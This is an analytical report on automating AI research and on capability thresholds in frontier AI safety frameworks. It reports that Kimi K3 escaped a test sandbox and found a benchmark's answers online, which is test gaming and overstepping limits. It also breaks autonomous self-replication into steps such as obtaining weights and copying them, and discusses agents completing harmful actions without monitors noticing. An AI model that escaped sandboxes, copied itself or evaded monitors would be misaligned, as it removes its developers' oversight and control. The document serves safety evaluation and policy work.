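In 2024, coding was only part of what made AI research hard to automate. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from extra time.

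Agents now make better use of long runs. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours of processor time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Kirgis and colleagues found no engineering step that their agents could not do. The claim that judgement has replaced coding as the bottleneck is well supported for research projects that an agent runs alone, although the evidence comes from few projects.

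The claim is weaker for AI research as companies do it, because people can supply the missing judgement. If engineering takes half of a team's time and AI does it almost instantly, the team can work twice as fast without the AI having any judgement, provided the team has enough computing power. So METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with poor results on open-ended research.

Research judgement becomes critical when AI progress has to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself across most of the range of benefits that economists think better researchers could plausibly bring. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments account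 for more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used their results in a well-known forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, will improve as fast as the part it does, which looks like a particularly doubtful assumption.

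### Is judgement one skill?

Other tests suggest that choosing problems is a separate ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. With so few pairs, the margin of error was about ten points either way, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

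Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better but unusual ideas would do badly on them. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain by a single skill. The best models beat experts at getting a higher score from a fixed amount of compute, but they are worse at telling a real gain from noise, near chance at picking the better proposal, and poor at starting again after a failure. Collaborators on the study by Kirgis and colleagues watched the agents fail but disagree about why. Some blame faulty reasoning, and others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion.

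"Judgement" is therefore a catch-all term for the skills that AI research still requires once models can do the engineering. An evaluator who treats it as a single keystone skill might test only how well models choose experiments, find that they outperform experts, and wrongly conclude that the last obstacle to automating AI research is gone.

### Task length, feedback and the definition of success

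Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both of the most detailed studies. It was roughly as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal, but the two papers it produced in Kirgis and colleagues' study received clear rejections. The studies used different scaffolds, but the difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast.

The length of the runs can't explain much of the difference, since the agents had up to five days in one study and six in the other. But the unpublished papers had taken months of human work, whereas TasteVal's experts were paid for at most about 76 hours per attempt.

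Feedback matters more. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts never tried the harder version, so they might have lost just as much. A loss of half would be serious, but it seems too small to turn an expert-level researcher into one whose papers nobody would accept. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had feedback, as detailed written reviews, but they had no numerical score for judging whether a new approach was better than the last.

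The largest difference between the studies may be how they define success. TasteVal gives credit for any improvement that experts could also have made. Kirgis and colleagues ask for a contribution that specialists would publish, and METR's staff ask whether the result is useful to them. A model that excels at refining known methods would do very well on TasteVal and badly on the other two.

A new experiment could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of how success is defined. The detector question suits this because a detector either detects a change in the data or misses it. One group of agents could receive their score on a hidden test after each attempt, while another received only written reviews, and the same experts could grade both groups' papers. A third group could have a human adviser who only told them when to abandon an approach. If that advice alone made the papers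 publishable, knowing when to abandon an approach would be a strong candidate for a keystone skill in automated research.

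## Safety rules triggered by enabling skills

Safety rules for AI models usually take effect when a model reaches some level of ability, so their writers must decide which ability to monitor. If a model might attack computer networks on its own, its developer could require extra safeguards once it can carry out such an attack. The developer could instead act earlier, once the model has a skill the attack depends on, such as working for hours without losing track. A third option is to withhold an affordance, such as internet access. Most current rules are triggered by the harmful ability itself, but they contain elements of the other approaches.

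### Thresholds for harmful abilities

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first, the enabling capability threshold, when it gains an ability that could enable extreme harm. The developer then assesses the risk more rigorously and may strengthen its basic protections. The developer uses the second threshold, for acceptable training or deployment, to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This "if-then" structure lets developers put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them.

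Meta's example of an enabling capability is PhD-level proficiency in biology, which has far more harmless uses than harmful ones. So the distinction between a harmful capability and an enabling skill is already unclear in practice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it, and requires safeguards during development as well at the "Critical" threshold. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for legal purposes that sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. A model reaches the middle cyber tier if it helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The lowest loss-of-control tier describes a model that reliably completes complex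 tasks with many steps and shows basic awareness of its situation. Both are enabling skills, but OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

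Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if models become able to replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies effective training scale by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about a doubling, with a wide range, which puts it right at this threshold. The comparison is rough because METR and Anthropic use different baselines, but it shows that a developer could cross such a threshold before anyone is sure it has.

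Anthropic described a similar problem with an earlier version of this threshold in February 2026, writing that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed it and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. In its current policy, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

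### Acting on component skills

Apollo Research had proposed such thresholds in February 2025. The proposal arranges precursory capabilities on a scale from basic skills to abilities close to an unacceptable risk, using the example of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals.

Apollo Research suggests two uses for the scale. Developers would tell government institutes such as AISI about a precursory capability as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would warn one another. Companies could also use these capabilities as triggers in their safety rules. Apollo Research expects this to give earlier warning, a more detailed picture of risk, and warning signs that different developers can compare. It wants the Frontier Model Forum to lead the first round of agreement on definitions, and standards bodies to settle them eventually.

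Under the "but for" definition, the harm is impossible without the precursory skill, so a model that lacks the skill is safe in that respect, but one that has it may still be far from dangerous. Suppose 15 of 20 models have the skill, and two of those 15 can cause the harm. A trigger based on the skill catches both dangerous models but also fires for 13 harmless ones. Once all 20 models have the skill, the trigger no longer distinguishes between them. Developers can use such a trigger to exempt weak models from expensive tests, but it is a poor way to choose which models need strict safeguards.

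A keystone skill works differently as a trigger because the harm may be possible without it. An agent without lasting memory may still occasionally complete a long intrusion, so lacking a keystone skill does not prove that a model is safe. But gaining one can change many test results at once, so it is a good reason to repeat old tests.

### Withholding an affordance

A developer can also limit a model's access instead of its skills. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Connecting a model to more internal systems could therefore push it over this threshold without further training. The safeguards Anthropic recommends include dividing up those systems, restricting what models can do in them, and reviewing the code that models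 write.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of the company's safety rules under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's top cyber tier includes a "tool-augmented model", and its top biology tier includes a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment. Keeping a model away from such equipment would therefore be a safeguard, but it would not lower the model's tier.

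Limits on access can fail. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online. An agent may also have another way to do the same job. In the computer-use experiments, an agent that lost its screenshots and mouse did just as well using the accessibility tree. Evaluators therefore need to test what an agent can still do with the limit in place.

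Whether a limit works also depends on who controls the agent's environment. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withhold a tool, but a customer may connect the model's output to their own tool. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control which tools people give the model.

### A chain for autonomous replication

In autonomous replication, an agent copies itself to another machine and keeps running there without human help. This ability shows how a change in a single step can fail to trigger a rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework put autonomous replication among its research categories, which cover risks that are still poorly understood or hard to test.

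*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits replication into sub-tasks, including finding the agent's own files, obtaining the model's weights, copying files between machines, starting the copy and running commands. Its 35-item test combines the success rates on the sub-tasks into one score.

The invented figures below show what can go wrong if that score is an average. The last row assumes that the agent must complete all five steps and that the steps are independent.

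| | Model A | Model B | Model A after learning one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find its own files | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Obtain the weights | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| Copy files to another machine | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Start the copy | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Run commands | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Average | 76% | 76% | 94% |
| Whole chain | 0% | 25% | 73% |

Models A and B have the same average, but only B can replicate. Learning the missing step raises A's average by 18 points and its chance of replicating from zero to 73%. A safety rule triggered at an average of 75% would have applied to A before it could replicate, and one triggered at 95% would still not have applied once it could.

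The change almost disappears in the overall loss-of-control score, which Huang and colleagues calculate as

score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because an AI is likely to escape control only if it has the motive, the capability and a way to evade monitoring. Within each factor, they take averages. The replication test makes up half of the autonomy score, which makes up a third of the capability factor, so a rise of 18 points on the test adds only 3 points to capability. This would raise a capability factor of 0.60 to 0.63 and the overall score by 5%. For a specific scenario, they use only the relevant part of each factor, so a replication scenario could use the autonomy score alone. That score would rise by 9 points, which is still a small change for a model that has just become able to replicate.

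An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting the weakest step alongside the average. But a score of zero on a small test does not prove that the step is impossible. If the 35 items were divided equally among five steps, a model that succeeds at a step 20% of the time would fail all seven of that step's items about 21% of the time. An agent that can keep trying might still get past that step, or a human accomplice could do it for the agent.

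The overall score seems to predict misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when the agent completed a harmful action without the monitor detecting it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 when they compared models on individual scenarios. They built those scenarios from the same 13 traits that make up the score, so the correlation could be lower in situations that match those traits less closely.

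GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attributed to the difference in monitoring evasion. A rule based only on skills would treat the two models alike. This is a serious weakness when the danger is a misaligned agent, but less so when a person deliberately directs a model to cause harm.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

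Another option is to remove a dangerous skill before release. Huang and colleagues did not try this because they believe current techniques cannot remove specific knowledge without substantially reducing a model's general usefulness. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 as the successor to K3. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do.

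Moonshot tested four models on exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is close to an ablation of training data. Leaving the material out lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model, trained without it, still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained without the material.

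Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of its hacking skill may have come from general practice at programming and long tasks. The base model may also have already contained a good deal of knowledge about software flaws. If Moonshot's cuts affected only the later training, that knowledge would remain, and the model would have become better at using it.

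The 9.5-point difference may understate the effect of the cuts, since the uncut version already scored near the maximum. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed three such exploits in a row and each succeeded independently, the uncut version would complete it 74% of the time and the released version 53%. Their predecessor, K3, would complete it only 4% of the time, so the released version would still be far more dangerous.

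K3 did well on general benchmarks but never ran arbitrary code on the target in the joint UK–US test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have lacked the right training examples. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) instead finds that K3 trails the best models more in staying reliable over long tasks and adapting after setbacks than in basic cyber knowledge.

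K3.1 Pro's large gain despite the removal of hacking material fits Irregular's explanation better, although the tests differ. If Irregular is right, much of the remaining hacking skill depends on the persistence and ability to fix errors that make a coding agent useful. A developer can leave out specialist material without losing much, but few would remove those general skills, because customers pay for them.

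Removing the material from one model also provides little protection if attackers can choose another. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights could also try to train the missing skill back in.

### Early warning, universal skills and added tools

The best argument for using enabling skills as triggers is that they give early warning. Developers need time to build safeguards, and a threshold based on a complete attack or an automated research team leaves them little time to do so. Component tests also take fewer resources than full simulations, so a developer can repeat them often during training.

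Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that enabling skills are worth monitoring. The models they tested differed little in their scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, from 0.58 to 0.74, but varied considerably more in autonomy and cyber ability. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, scored about as well as the others on hazardous knowledge but much worse on autonomy. Testing only hazardous knowledge would have missed this more important difference between the models.

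A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. On Moonshot's test, hacking scores rose from 33% to 81% within one generation of models. If the component skills had improved only slightly earlier, a developer would have had little time to react.

The main objection is that enabling skills are so widely useful that they soon become universal. A rule triggered by code execution would now apply to every capable model, and strict safeguards for all of them would hinder a great deal of harmless work. The rule could instead specify a level of skill or a combination, such as reliable work over several days together with lasting memory. It could also have a milder consequence, such as requiring a more realistic test. In the 20-model example, the 13 false alarms would then lead to 13 extra tests, which may be reasonable if it means catching two dangerous models. Someone would still have to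 keep raising the level and choosing new skills as the bottleneck changed.

Universal skills also make it harder to decide what to compare a new model with. If developers count only the risk that a model adds to what is already available, many small increases can add up unnoticed, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Fifteen releases that each increased an attacker's chance of success by 5% would roughly double it. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's middle biology tier, for example, compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021.

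Users can also add tools and better scaffolds after release, so a model may gain abilities that it did not have when its developer tested it. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on ability and allows a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Developers can also test models with the tools that users are likely to add, and retest models that they still host. These measures would not let a developer recall an open-weight model that later proved dangerous. But later gains in ability are a problem for every one-off capability test, including tests for the harmful abilities themselves, so they are no reason to prefer those tests as triggers.

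### Would one general measure do as well?

If skills rise together, developers could track a single measure of general capability instead of choosing among skills. A natural candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI, the research group that makes it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines an earlier set of 39 benchmarks with principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few patterns underlying many scores. The first pattern, general capability across all the benchmarks, accounts for about half of the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all Claude models. The remaining patterns are consistent with noise.

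In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These figures may overstate how closely skills are linked. Some pairs had only five models in common, and models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. In the principal component analysis, Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from the available ones, which could have strengthened the pattern shared across benchmarks.

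Researchers disagree about whether one factor is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found a single general factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four axes, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves room for dangerous exceptions. If scores followed a normal distribution, about 8% of models with exactly average general capability would be in the top 16% for a skill from another category. A rule based only on general capability would miss them. Kimi K3 was an exception in the other direction, since it was worse at writing exploits than its general scores suggested. A developer could create a dangerous exception by training an otherwise ordinary model intensively on hacking.

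Epoch AI also distinguishes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI thinks the Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent view. The difference matters for safety rules because, in a contingent world, general scores could stop predicting a dangerous skill as soon as a developer changed its priorities. Reality seems to be somewhere in between, since most of K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking came with general training, but the specialist material still made a measurable difference.

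A general measure is still a sensible first filter because it takes few resources to run, and a developer can use it to decide when to run more demanding tests. Component tests would be worth the extra effort if they predicted the results of realistic simulations better than the general measure alone. Huang and colleagues come close to testing this, but their score also includes motives and monitoring evasion, so its success does not show that testing separate skills improves prediction. A better experiment would run the general measure, a set of skill tests and a realistic task on many models, then check whether the skill tests improved predictions of task results for models with similar general scores.
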